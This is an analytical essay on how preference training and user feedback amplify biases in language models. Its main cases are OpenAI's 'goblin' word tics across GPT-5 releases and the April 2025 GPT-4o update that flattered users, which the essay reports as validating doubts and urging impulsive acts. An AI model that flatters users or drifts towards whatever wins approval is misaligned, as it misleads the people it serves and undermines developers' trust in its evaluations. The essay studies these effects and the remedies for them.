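A YouTube audit by Ribeiro and colleagues (2020) documented increased exposure to extreme content along chains of recommendations, while Guess and colleagues (2023) found no short-term filter-bubble effect on political attitudes. Both findings could be correct. Audits, which often use automated accounts to follow one recommendation after another, measure what a platform offers. They don't show how many people would follow the same path or whether watching would change their views. A null result over a short period also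 doesn't rule out slower effects, and a field experiment by Levy (2021) found that algorithmic exposure to news can increase polarisation.

### Why field effects are often smaller

Many simulations assume that people follow recommendations much more closely than they do. In Mansoury and colleagues' simulation, users picked only from the recommended list, and the retail simulations produced their most dramatic results under full adoption. Real users also search, follow links and take advice from friends. If these outside choices are independent of the system, they act like the reference data in a curated loop, where an equal mix of picks and unchanged data held long answers at 52.5%. They provide less protection if people outside the system also follow popularity.

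Tastes are also partly stable. According to Jiang and colleagues, a 2015 study of Facebook found that individual choices contributed more to echo chambers than the algorithm did. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes how a better option can recover even when most people follow the crowd. If the option remains visible and enough people choose it anyway, their choices encourage others to choose it too, and it may eventually take the lead.

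Some field experiments may underestimate the feedback loop's effects. If a platform turns off personal recommendations for randomly chosen users, they still see a catalogue and popularity counts that everyone else's behaviour has influenced. Comparing them with other users measures the direct effect of receiving recommendations, but misses much of the effect of repeated retraining on the whole market. Music Lab avoided this problem by keeping whole populations apart, which may be one reason its effects were so large.

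### What carries over to preference training

Recommenders often treat past clicks as evidence that people like an item, so being common raises an item's score. This rich-get-richer effect doesn't carry over to a reward model trained on pairs, because each label records only which of two answers a rater preferred. The reward gap between long and short answers therefore stays the same however common long answers become. The closest equivalent of a recommender loop is training a new model to imitate the outputs people picked, because popular kinds of output then supply more of the next training data.

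Most recommenders rank items separately for each user, whereas standard preference training produces one policy for everyone. The closest comparison is therefore a recommender that shows everyone the same list of popular items. In simulations by Chaney and colleagues, this method made randomly paired users most alike. Findings about personal filter bubbles apply poorly to preference training, because one user's choices barely affect a policy trained on everybody's labels. Those findings would be more relevant to a chatbot that adapted separately to each person.

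Paid raters see both answers in every pair, so developers don't have to guess what a missing click means. That problem returns when ordinary users provide the feedback. Chen, Dong and colleagues describe research that compared ratings of randomly assigned items with ratings of items people chose themselves. People tended to rate things they liked, and were more likely to rate something if it was particularly good or bad. Users who press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button are probably just as selective.

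Recommenders choose from existing items, while a language model writes its own answers. A neglected film stays in the catalogue, and a later version of the system can recommend it, but a kind of answer that a policy has stopped writing is harder to recover unless developers supply examples. A fixed catalogue also limits how extreme recommendations can become, but a policy can write answers longer than any in its training data. Simulations of recommenders may therefore underestimate how far a feature such as length could grow. The catalogue limits recommendations less when producers respond to demand, and Chaney and colleagues note that Amazon and Netflix already base new productions on what their customers consume.

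Chen, Dong and colleagues describe showing users random items as an effective way to break the feedback loop, but one that harms the user's experience and the company's profits. Exploration is easier in preference training because developers can show paid raters unusual answers without giving them to customers. This helps correct a reward model that has seen too few short answers, but it doesn't change the raters' own bias. Jiang and colleagues found that a little randomness can speed up drift, and this may apply to preference training too, since a wider search may turn up answers that the raters' bias favors even more strongly.

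The number of retrainings is a poor basis for comparing recommender simulations with preference training. The simulations retrained their recommenders between 20 and 90 times, more than the 14 stages of data collection for Llama 2, but each retraining may have changed the system much less. One round of preference training at β = 0.1 can raise the share of long answers from 50% to 88%, whereas adding one film per user would increase Mansoury and colleagues' data by less than 1%. Barlacchi and colleagues left the effect of retraining frequency for future work, so there is no sound way to convert recommender updates into rounds of preference training.

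In the 2026 simulation, researchers who compared only the final adoption rates would have missed the decline over time, and those who followed only one rate could have blamed recommendations for a decline that also occurred without them. The test of rater bias proposed earlier includes runs without the added bonus to avoid the second mistake.

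## Two habits that grew in deployed ChatGPT models

Companies rarely publish controlled tests of how a bias grows in their chatbots. The closest public evidence comes from OpenAI's explanations of two habits in ChatGPT. From late 2025, ChatGPT's models mentioned goblins and other creatures more and more often, and in April 2025, an update to GPT-4o caused ChatGPT to flatter users.

### Creature words from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4

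In November 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), staff then checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked them to include both in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" 52%. OpenAI didn't find these increases especially alarming at the time.

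A very slight preference could produce a rise of that size. An increase of 175% means "goblin" appears 2.75 times as often, and because the word is rare, its odds grow by about the same factor. In the formula for one round at β = 0.1, this takes a reward gap of 0.10, which corresponds to raters choosing the goblin answer 52.5% of the time. But OpenAI hasn't published its β or the reward gap, and it describes the rewards for creature metaphors as "particularly high", so the preference may not have been slight.

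With GPT-5.4, staff and users noticed a bigger increase. OpenAI traced much of it to "Nerdy", one of several personalities users could select in ChatGPT. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

Part of the difference came from Nerdy's instructions, which told the model to use language playfully. To see whether training had also contributed, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers the model wrote to the same tasks during reinforcement learning. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers without them. This is a share of datasets, not of answer pairs, so it can't be converted into preference odds.

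The comparison doesn't establish why the answers mentioning creatures scored higher. The creature words may have raised the scores themselves, or they may have appeared alongside a playful style that did, just as rewarding length can also spread bullet points. OpenAI's explanation refers to high rewards for creature metaphors, but its outline of the process starts with a reward for playful style. Scoring each answer before and after replacing only the goblin with another image would help separate the two possibilities.

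It is also unclear whether people's tastes were involved. OpenAI doesn't say whether the Nerdy reward came from human ratings, from a model following written criteria, or from something else. Shortly before the company explained the habit, the online post *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* collected guesses about it. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that a couple of raters had been very fond of goblin imagery and that a quirk of training had exaggerated their influence. A commenter later declared Alexander right, but OpenAI confirmed only that a reward had favoured the creatures. This was rater bias if raters shared a taste for goblins, but closer to reward-model error if a grading model wrongly scored goblin references as witty.

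### Spread to prompts without the personality

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, yet mentions of goblins also became more common without them. The company tracked the words during training and found that mentions grew by nearly the same proportion with and without the instructions.

The formula for the optimal policy doesn't predict this, because it treats every prompt separately. A prompt with no reward for goblins should keep the reference policy's rate. But one network writes all the answers, so a change learned on one kind of prompt can carry over to others. Suppose training triples a word's rate everywhere. The word might go from 1 to 3 in every 100 Nerdy answers, and from 1 to 3 in every 10,000 ordinary answers. Few users would notice the second change, but ordinary prompts are so numerous that their answers still contained a third of ChatGPT's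 mentions of goblins.

Outside evidence supports the rise but doesn't establish its cause. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* quotes Arena, the public voting site, as saying that GPT models' use of creature words changed over time in its own traffic, where it added no instruction against creatures. In the post's own small test, GPT-5.5 mentioned no goblins in ten answers about fantasy and adventure. The post treats its largely negative results as evidence that preference training wasn't the cause. Ten answers are too few for that, since a word that appears in 1% of answers would be missing from all ten about 90% of the time.

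### How model outputs return as training data

A laboratory can pass a habit from one model to the next without continuing to train the same network. Before reinforcement learning, developers fine-tune a model on examples of good answers. Humans or existing models write these examples, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In the goblin case, OpenAI describes a loop in which the reward favours playful answers, some of which contain the tic, so the tic becomes more common in the answers the model writes during training. Developers then use some of those answers as fine-tuning examples, and the model learns to produce the tic even more readily.

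OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". The words "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" had also become tics, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

This route weakens the protection that a fixed reference seems to offer. A reference trained on the previous generation's answers already contains some of the earlier habit, much as a moving reference would. This is true even if a laboratory starts every generation from a newly trained base model and keeps the reference fixed throughout reinforcement learning.

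A simple calculation shows when such a loop would run away. Suppose fine-tuning makes a model use a rare word as often as its examples do, and reinforcement learning then multiplies that rate by k. If the previous model wrote a fraction f of the examples and people wrote the rest, using the word at rate h, then

next rate = k × [(1 − f) × h + f × current rate].

With k = 1.5 and half of the examples written by the previous model (f = 0.5), the word's frequency levels off at three times the human rate. If the previous model wrote 80% of them, the frequency grows by more than 20% per generation while the word is still rare. The frequency levels off only if f × k is less than 1. When the reward is neutral (k = 1), copying alone doesn't cause growth, and the human examples gradually dilute any excess left by earlier rewards.

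OpenAI hasn't published either number, but the calculation helps explain the most puzzling part. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it used creature words more than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. Reused outputs are an obvious possible cause, but copying alone doesn't make the words more frequent, so something must still have favoured them. Developers may have curated the outputs by picking high-scoring answers as examples, or the Nerdy reward may still have been active when OpenAI trained GPT-5.5. OpenAI began that training before it found the cause, and it doesn't say which rewards the run included.

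OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and creature words became less common in GPT-5.4 Thinking's answers. It also removed the reward that favoured these words and filtered examples containing them out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, so the company added an instruction to Codex. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that the instruction forbids mentioning goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they are unambiguously relevant to the request. This suppresses the words without removing the habit from the model, and OpenAI published a command for users who want to switch the instruction off.

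Filtering by word may also miss related tics. Similarly, models told to avoid the character names they used most began to overuse others. OpenAI's post gives no measurements from a model trained after the fixes.

The creature words are still the clearest public example of a habit growing across several generations of a deployed model, but they are weaker evidence that slight rater bias caused the growth. Each release changed more than the rewards, and OpenAI didn't report training a comparison model without the Nerdy reward or without the reused answers.

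### The flattering GPT-4o update

User ratings played a documented part in the GPT-4o case. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025. The new version praised users excessively, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published within days, attributed this behaviour to too much focus on short-term feedback.

The longer explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, describes how the reward changed. OpenAI combines several signals, including whether an answer is correct and safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

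Changing the weights on the reward signals can reverse the direction of training even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose the primary signal scores agreeing with a false belief 0.3 lower than correcting it, while the user signal scores it 0.5 higher. If the user signal gets a fifth of the total weight, the combined reward gap is −0.14, and training at β = 0.1 lowers agreement from 50% to 20%. If it gets half the weight, the gap is +0.10, and agreement rises to 73%. These figures are invented, but they show how a single update could produce a large change without small changes accumulating over many rounds.

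Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings also differ from paid raters' labels because a user rates one answer on its own and usually wrote the prompt. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people favour agreement more strongly when they judge answers to their own prompts. If so, this kind of feedback should be especially likely to favour agreement. OpenAI says only that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses".

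It is uncertain how much of the flattery came from the thumbs ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and included fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that the changes may have contributed in combination. The company had some evidence that memory made sycophancy worse in particular cases, but none that it did so broadly. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report more definitely that OpenAI's teams identified the cause as too much weight on exchanges that users had liked. Their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Neither account describes a version retrained without the ratings, which would have measured their contribution.

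### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI's automated tests of the new version generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The company also gave the new version to a small share of users in an A/B test. It judged such tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The model had learned to win the approval of these same users, so a bias in their ratings would make the update look better.

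The A/B result still suggests that training had exploited a real preference, which is what rater bias would produce. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, users preferred the answers of the winning candidate, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. If the reward had merely predicted users' tastes badly, users should have disliked the new answers. The evidence is limited, because engineers had also tried to improve the candidates at science and coding, and users may have liked HH partly for those reasons.

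OpenAI says that expert testers found the model's behaviour slightly "off" but that sycophancy wasn't explicitly flagged in its hands-on testing. Three employees gave a somewhat different account, telling Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone set up a channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. In both accounts, the company gave more weight to users' response and released the update.

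Many users objected as soon as they got the new version. One mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", and the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. The complaints don't necessarily contradict the A/B test, since the most vocal users may have different tastes from the average user, and a flattering answer may please someone once but annoy them after a weekend. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours.

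Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version, from late March, was also sycophantic. OpenAI kept it to preserve gains in mathematics, science and coding. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, which suggests that sycophancy grew over more than one update. But OpenAI didn't compare sycophancy across successive versions in either of its explanations, so only a sudden change is documented.

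OpenAI promised to give users' long-term satisfaction more weight, test for sycophancy before release and block launches over behaviour problems. It also promised users a choice of default personalities. The reward used to train one such personality, Nerdy, later encouraged the model to mention goblins.

### Measurements since the rollback

The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI scored its next main model's answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as part of the reward in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, where lower scores are better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, the main GPT-5 model 0.052 and the version that reasons before answering 0.040. In early tests on real traffic, sycophantic answers were less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

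Some improvement on the fixed test was to be expected because training had targeted a similar score. The result on real traffic is more informative, but its baseline is the GPT-4o version in use by August 2025, not the one OpenAI withdrew in April. PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*, a Hungarian report from October 2026, still relied on these figures and presented the 0.145 as 14.5% of answers, although OpenAI describes it as a score for the level of sycophancy.

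OpenAI still had an incentive to please users. Some users found GPT-5 cold, and in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. A memo linked to that message set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

Later studies of many companies' models suggest that the wider problem persists. *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026) describes research published in *Science* in March 2026, in which human respondents endorsed the actions of people seeking advice 39% of the time and 11 models did so 49 percentage points more often. In an experiment with 2,405 people, those who talked to a flattering model were more eager to use it again, so a developer who measures success by repeat visits would tend to reward flattery.

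Губайловский, in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, reports a Stanford study by Owen Queen and a colleague. They tested 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026 for 50 weaknesses described in earlier papers, using the original prompts. Nearly half of the weaknesses had practically vanished from the newer models, but three had grown stronger, including the tendency to agree with the user. OpenAI's figures can still be right, since they cover one company's models up to August 2025 and use different conversations. The Stanford trend can't be attributed to preference training alone, because newer models also differ in their size, data and other training.

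## When people's preferences shift towards the model's output

The calculations so far assumed that raters' preferences never change. If reading a model's answers makes people like that kind of answer more, their preference strengthens as the feature grows, and even a fixed reference may not limit the feature's growth.

In the earlier example, a 55% preference produces 88% long answers, with a fixed, evenly split reference and β = 0.1. If the raters' preference moves a tenth of the way towards the model's share of long answers after every round, it rises to 58%, 62% and 66% over three rounds, and the next two models write long answers 97% and 99% of the time. Both figures continue towards 100%. The raters change much less if they keep a stable underlying taste, so that the effects of exposure don't accumulate. If nine tenths of their preference always reflects the original 55% and one tenth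 reflects the latest model, the raters level off at 59% and the model at 98%.

### People working with a biased algorithm

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) studied this kind of influence in experiments with 1,401 people. In the main experiment, 50 people each saw 100 arrays of 12 faces, for half a second per array, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half of the arrays were more sad, but participants judged 53.1% of all arrays to be more sad. This share was highest in the first block of trials, at 56.7%, and averaged 51.9% in the later blocks.

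The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 judgements, and it classified 65.3% of new arrays as sad. When they trained the same network on correct labels, it was right 96% of the time and had almost no bias.

Noise in the human labels explains much of the increase. A network trained on correct labels with an added bias of three percentage points ended up with a bias of three points. A network trained on random labels with the same bias, so that 53% were "sad", called every array sad. If the faces provide no information about the label, a network that must choose one answer does best by always choosing the more common one. A Bradley-Terry reward model would instead represent the 53% as a small difference in score. The closer parallel in preference training is a reward model used as a labeller, as in iterative DPO.

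Fifty new participants then worked with the biased network. On their own, they had called 49.9% of arrays sad. Over the next 300 trials, they judged each array, saw the network's answer and could change theirs. They changed their answer in 32.7% of the cases where the network disagreed. The answers they gave before seeing the network's also shifted. In the last of six blocks, they initially called 61.4% of arrays sad, which was about three quarters of the way from their original rate to the network's.

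Glickman and Sharot also replaced the network with people. Another 50 participants saw the original group's judgements and then called 54.8% of new arrays sad, not measurably different from the original 53.1%. A further 50 people worked with those answers and showed no measurable shift. The researchers misled two more groups of 50 about whether their partner was a person or an AI.

| Source of the partner's answers | What participants believed | Called sad, first block | Called sad, last block | Changed their answer after disagreement |
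|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AI | AI | 50.7% | 61.4% | 33% |
| AI | Person | 50.5% | 55.3% | 17% |
| People | AI | 49.0% | 54.6% | 32% |
| People | Person | 51.5% on average | no measurable trend | 11% |

Both the AI's stronger bias and people's trust in an AI contributed to the shift. That trust had some basis, since the network was right on 66% of arrays and the people who had supplied its labels were right on 63%. No group ended above its partner's rate, so the network enlarged the bias and people then moved towards it. The main experiment followed this process only once, without training a second network on the shifted participants' answers, which would have shown whether the bias kept growing.

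In another task, 120 people estimated what share of moving dots went to the right. An algorithm that overstated the share by 25 percentage points raised their estimates by about two points, and by five in a follow-up with longer exposure. An accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. The two algorithms had equally large effects, but participants thought the accurate one had influenced them more.

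The remaining main experiment, with 100 people, is closer to ordinary use of a generative model because participants saw only its output. They chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, before and after viewing pictures of financial managers made by the image generator Stable Diffusion. White men appeared in 85% of the pictures. Participants chose the white man 32.4% of the time before seeing them and 38.2% afterwards. In a comparison group that saw abstract patterns instead, the share fell slightly, from 28.4% to 27.3%.

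These experiments test judgement well, but they don't directly test taste. Someone may treat an AI's answer as evidence about a face without coming to enjoy sadder faces. Glickman and Sharot also didn't test whether the shift lasted.

A model may change raters' preferences more easily when its output exaggerates what they already like than when it goes against it. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments in which 782 people chose character traits for strangers' faces, first alone and then with recommendations presented as coming from an AI. Recommendations that matched gender stereotypes strengthened participants' existing bias, while those that contradicted stereotypes reversed it but had less influence overall. The experiments measured judgments about faces, so the result may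 not hold for preferences. Participants could also see the recommendations as they chose, so some may simply have followed the advice.

### Writing assistants and opinions

Writing with a biased assistant can change what people say they believe. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), 1,506 people wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others received suggestions from a version of GPT-3 instructed to favour one side. Those with an assistant were about twice as likely to argue its side. In a survey afterwards, 45% of people whose assistant favoured social media said that it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone.

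Convenience explains part of the difference in the posts, since people who wrote quickly followed the assistant more. But people who spent four to six minutes on the task also shifted towards its view, and on average participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion. The researchers made the assistants strongly one-sided, so the result doesn't show what effect a slight bias would have.

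*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports the same kind of shift in two experiments with 2,582 people. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Most participants didn't notice the bias or its influence, and warning them about it didn't reduce the effect. Scientific American reports that attitudes shifted even among people who used none of the suggested text, so the effect doesn't depend on people defending suggestions they had accepted.

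*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation based on 19 interviews and 1,291 writing sessions. Writers often read the assistant's suggestions before they had finished forming their own ideas, then developed the suggested ones. They still felt in full control because they could edit the text.

An opinion acquired this way could affect later preference labels through what Shapira and colleagues call self-agreement. If a model has spread a false belief among raters, they may favour that belief more strongly in the next batch of labels.

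Assistants also change people's writing without necessarily changing their taste. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which three models revised 86 student essays from 2021, using comments from human experts. The models changed the essays' meaning more than the students' own revisions did, and they shifted different essays in similar directions, even when asked only to correct grammar. New "human" writing may therefore be a poor source of reference data unaffected by models. Assistants can also change ratings. At a 2026 machine-learning conference, models had written or heavily edited 21% of the peer reviews, and those reviews gave scores one point higher on average.

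### A model of changing outputs and changing tastes

Wei and colleagues model the full loop mathematically. They represent each output as a unit vector of features, such as tone or topic, and users' current preferences as a vector w. An output's reward is the dot product of the two, so it is high when the output has the features that users favour.

Curation works as in the theory by Ferbach and colleagues, except that a number τ multiplies every reward before users choose. A larger τ makes users more decisive. Developers then train the next model on a mixture of picks and reference data, and users' preferences move towards the new model's average output:

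next model = (1 − c) × reference data + c × picks

next preference = (1 − a) × current preference + a × average features of the next model's outputs.

Here c is the share of picks in the training data, and a is how fast users adapt. Wei and colleagues write this speed as β, which is unrelated to the KL penalty.

Without reference data, training can settle on any output. Once the model produces only that output and users' preferences match its features, neither the model nor the preferences change further. An early advantage determines which output training settles on, and that advantage can come from the model alone.

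Suppose long and short answers have unrelated features, and users start with no preference between them. Users pick from pairs of answers, with τ = 5 and a = 0.1. If the first model writes long answers 55% of the time, the share reaches 90% after ten rounds, and users then choose the long answer in 80% of mixed pairs. If the first model starts at 45%, the share falls to 10%. Had users' preferences stayed evenly split, the shares would have stayed at 55% and 45%.

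Wei and colleagues prove this lock-in only for an output that is already far ahead. If the outputs' features are unrelated, the proof requires that output to make up more than seven eighths of what the model produces, and users' preferences must already be close to its features. The model locks in a set of features rather than one exact text, because two outputs with identical features always receive the same reward and can both survive.

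With enough reference data, the loop approaches the same end state from any starting point. The proof guarantees this only if c is below a limit that shrinks rapidly as users become more decisive. At τ = 5, picks would have to make up less than one ten-billionth of the training data. Even at τ = 0.1, where users can never prefer one output to another by more than 55% to 45%, the limit is about 12%.

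The real threshold can be far higher. In the example of long and short answers, it is 44% when τ = 5 and the reference data is evenly split. Above that, the end state again depends on the starting point, though it is less extreme than without reference data. If picks make up half of the training data, the share of long answers settles at about 64% or 36%, depending on which kind of answer was ahead early on.

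### Image and text experiments

Wei and colleagues tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs that Ferbach and colleagues also used. In each of 20 rounds, an image generator produced 10,000 pictures, simulated users picked 5,000 of them, and the generator trained on the picks. The share of airplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% when the users initially preferred airplanes, and cats came to dominate when they initially preferred cats. When real photographs made up 90% of the training data, the classes stayed close to equal whichever one the users initially preferred.

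A second type of image generator changed more slowly, reaching 58% to 59% airplanes after ten rounds in three runs. With GPT-2, a small language model, users who initially preferred sports news drove the share of sports news above 90% in ten rounds. The theory fitted GPT-2 less well. The model's output was uneven even when it trained only on balanced reference data, and the shares fluctuated from round to round.

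These runs provide little evidence about changing preferences, because curation with constant preferences would have produced much the same result. The starting preference was already so strong that a user would choose a clear picture of an airplane over a clear picture of anything else 99% of the time. The users also adapted very slowly, replacing at most 18% of their original preference in 20 rounds.

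When Wei and colleagues made users adapt 30 times faster, airplanes took over more slowly. The generator's early output was still balanced, which weakened the users' preference for airplanes before the growing number of airplanes strengthened that preference again. A more direct test would start with neutral users and give them models with different early leads.

The composition of the reference data also matters. Wei and colleagues wanted each of four classes to keep at least 8% of the output. All four fell below that level when a balanced set of photographs made up half of the training data, but stayed above it when photographs made up only a third and came almost entirely from those four classes.

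### Several models and their users

Companies' models can also train on one another's output. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* analyses two models that train on real data, each other's outputs and data curated by users. It assumes that preferences are constant, and proves that the models settle at one stable point if both use enough real data. But giving a model more curated data can then make it less appealing to its own users.

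The reversal happens when a side effect of users' picks feeds back through the other model. Suppose the picks make one model's answers one unit friendlier but also one unit less detailed. A second model learns from these answers, and the loss of detail makes its own answers 1.5 units less friendly. When the first model trains on the second model's answers, it ends up half a unit less friendly than it started. The paper's numerical example also ends with a loss of half a unit, but its feedback is so strong that repeated retraining would never settle there.

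The paper's image experiment provides better evidence. It used two generators, one with simulated users who preferred warm colours and one with simulated users who preferred cool colours. The researchers raised the share of curated pictures in the first generator's training data from 50% to 60%. This improved its results for its own users when at most 30% of its synthetic data came from the second generator, but worsened them when more than 30% did. Above that level, the second generator's users had picked many of the extra pictures for their cool colours.

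This conflict depends on users wanting different things. If two chatbots' users both prefer long answers, each model's output would push the other towards longer answers. The paper found a different obstacle in a small test with two language models, one summarising long articles and the other paraphrasing short texts. When each trained only on the other's data, its performance on its own task barely changed.

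### When people tire of a style

In Wei and colleagues' model, people's preferences always move towards what they see. The paper also considers users who respond less strongly when the output is far from their taste, but not users who come to dislike a feature because it has become too common. That reaction would counteract the loop, much as tiring of an item keeps interest from growing without limit in Jiang and colleagues' recommender model.

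Suppose raters' preference for long answers falls by one percentage point for every ten points by which the model's share of long answers exceeds 50%. With a fixed reference and β = 0.1, the share would settle near 74% instead of 88%. A stronger reaction can make the share unstable. If the preference falls by two points instead of one, and each round uses only new labels, the share keeps swinging between about 99% and 12%, because training exaggerates each change in taste before raters can respond to the result. Keeping labels from earlier rounds would reduce these swings.

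Some findings suggest that people react against a model's style, but the evidence is weak. Abdulhai and colleagues randomly gave 55 of 100 participants access to a language model for writing an essay on whether money leads to happiness. Heavy users were more likely to say that their essay was less creative and not in their own voice. Heavy use was also associated with an increase of nearly 70% in essays that took no side. But participants chose how much to use the model, and 12 refused to let it generate any of their text. They were also judging essays written in their own name, and people may dislike a style there that they would accept from a chatbot.

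The complaints about GPT-4o's flattery and ChatGPT's goblins show that users can object to a trait once it becomes conspicuous, but not that the same people liked it earlier and then tired of it. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* reports that sycophantic answers in the *Science* study of flattering models also increased users' trust and dependence, which suggests the opposite of growing tired. But liking a flattering answer doesn't mean that someone will like flattery more after months of exposure.

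Researchers could measure the change directly by having people rate a fixed set of answer pairs, then randomly assigning them to use chatbots with different styles for several weeks. Rating the same pairs again would show whether people's preferences had moved towards or away from their chatbot's style. A third rating, after a month without the chatbot, would show whether the change lasted. The answers should not come from the chatbots in the study, so that participants couldn't simply favour a product they recognised, and the answers in each pair should differ mainly in style.

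## Removing a known bias from the labels or the reward

A developer who knows which feature raters favour can try to remove that preference while collecting labels, training the reward model or optimising the policy. Restarting each round from the original model, mixing in reference data, or giving variety its own weight, as in Soft Preference Learning, can limit how far a bias grows, but these methods leave the raters' preference in the reward.

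### Changing how people label

The easiest change may be to have people judge answers to prompts they didn't write. This should reduce sycophancy if Shapira and colleagues' author-coupling conjecture is right, but the conjecture gives no reason to expect these raters to care less about length.

Clearer instructions may reduce raters' bias toward length. In a study by Bharadwaj and colleagues, raters had to justify each choice, and they rejected most padded answers. The annotators of Community Alignment also went through training and attention tests, and they explained 44% of their choices in writing. They favoured agreement less than raters in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena did, but these datasets also differ in their prompts and answers, so the instructions may not explain the difference.

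Raters also can't choose an answer that nobody shows them. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) measures this problem and introduces Community Alignment in response. The researchers asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose among four answers to everyday requests, such as travel or writing advice. Three of the answers expressed different values, for example a traditional, secular or balanced outlook. People's choices varied widely within every country. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, they almost always leaned towards secular values and individual autonomy, and away from tradition and from economic and physical security. Their answers matched the preferences of only 41% of people.

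Developers usually sample each candidate answer independently. Only 15% of sets of four candidates included an answer that expressed traditional values, and 30% included one that emphasised security. If every prompt were equally likely to produce a traditional answer, about 4% of answers would be traditional, and fewer than 8% of random pairs would give a rater a choice between a traditional answer and another kind.

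In negatively correlated sampling, including one kind of answer among the candidates makes a second of the same kind less likely. The researchers did this by asking one model to write four answers representing diverse values. The two shares rose to 60% and 53%.

To test the effect on training, they had GPT-4o choose the candidate that best expressed a given value, then fine-tuned models on these choices. When the candidates were sampled independently, even from 21 models, GPT-4o preferred the fine-tuned models to the originals about as often as expected by chance. When the candidates were negatively correlated and came from a single model, it preferred the fine-tuned models roughly 70% to 90% of the time. GPT-4o both labelled the data and judged the results, but it did both in every condition, so the comparison between sampling methods is fair.

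More varied candidates supply missing evidence but don't change what raters like. The method also adds only the kind of variety the prompt specifies.

Training on tied pairs can weaken a preference directly. If two answers differ in length but are equally good, training on the pair as a tie pulls their scores together. If half of the pairs that differ in length were ties like this, the longer answer's share would fall from 55% to 52.5%, and a model trained at β = 0.1 would write long answers 73% of the time instead of 88%. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) proposes choosing the ties that most reduce reliance on an irrelevant feature, which helps when developers can collect only a few. Deciding which answers are equally good is difficult, since raters who like length won't call such a pair a tie.

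### Correcting the reward model

Counterfactual data augmentation adds artificial pairs in which only the worse answer has the unwanted feature. Bharadwaj and colleagues started with labelled pairs in which neither answer had the feature. They used GPT-4o to rewrite the rejected answer so that it had the feature, and kept the chosen answer as the preferred one. They then fine-tuned reward models on a mix of these pairs and ordinary ones from Chatbot Arena.

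On average, the share of test pairs in which the scores contradicted the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Errors fell by 22.8 percentage points on vagueness, by 17.1 on jargon and by only 3.4 on length. General accuracy hardly changed. But errors rose from 12.6% to 17.3% on lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% on flattery. The reward models had already favoured flattery less often than people did, and the new pairs pushed them further in that direction. The answer with the feature loses in every artificial pair, so the model learns to penalize the feature rather than give it no weight.

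Whether the result for flattery is a failure depends on the developer's goal. The test treats the human majority's choice as correct, which makes sense when the problem is a reward model that doesn't match its raters' preferences. But a developer who considers the raters' own taste for flattery a bias would want the scores to move away from human choices.

*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) separates length from quality inside the reward model. The model gives each answer two scores that together must predict people's choices. Extra terms in the training loss make one score follow the answer's length and push the other towards zero correlation with it. The policy then trains on the second score alone. The correlation between reward and length fell almost to zero, while accuracy on unseen pairs fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. Eight students compared policies whose answers had similar average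 lengths, and preferred those trained with ODIN to those trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty.

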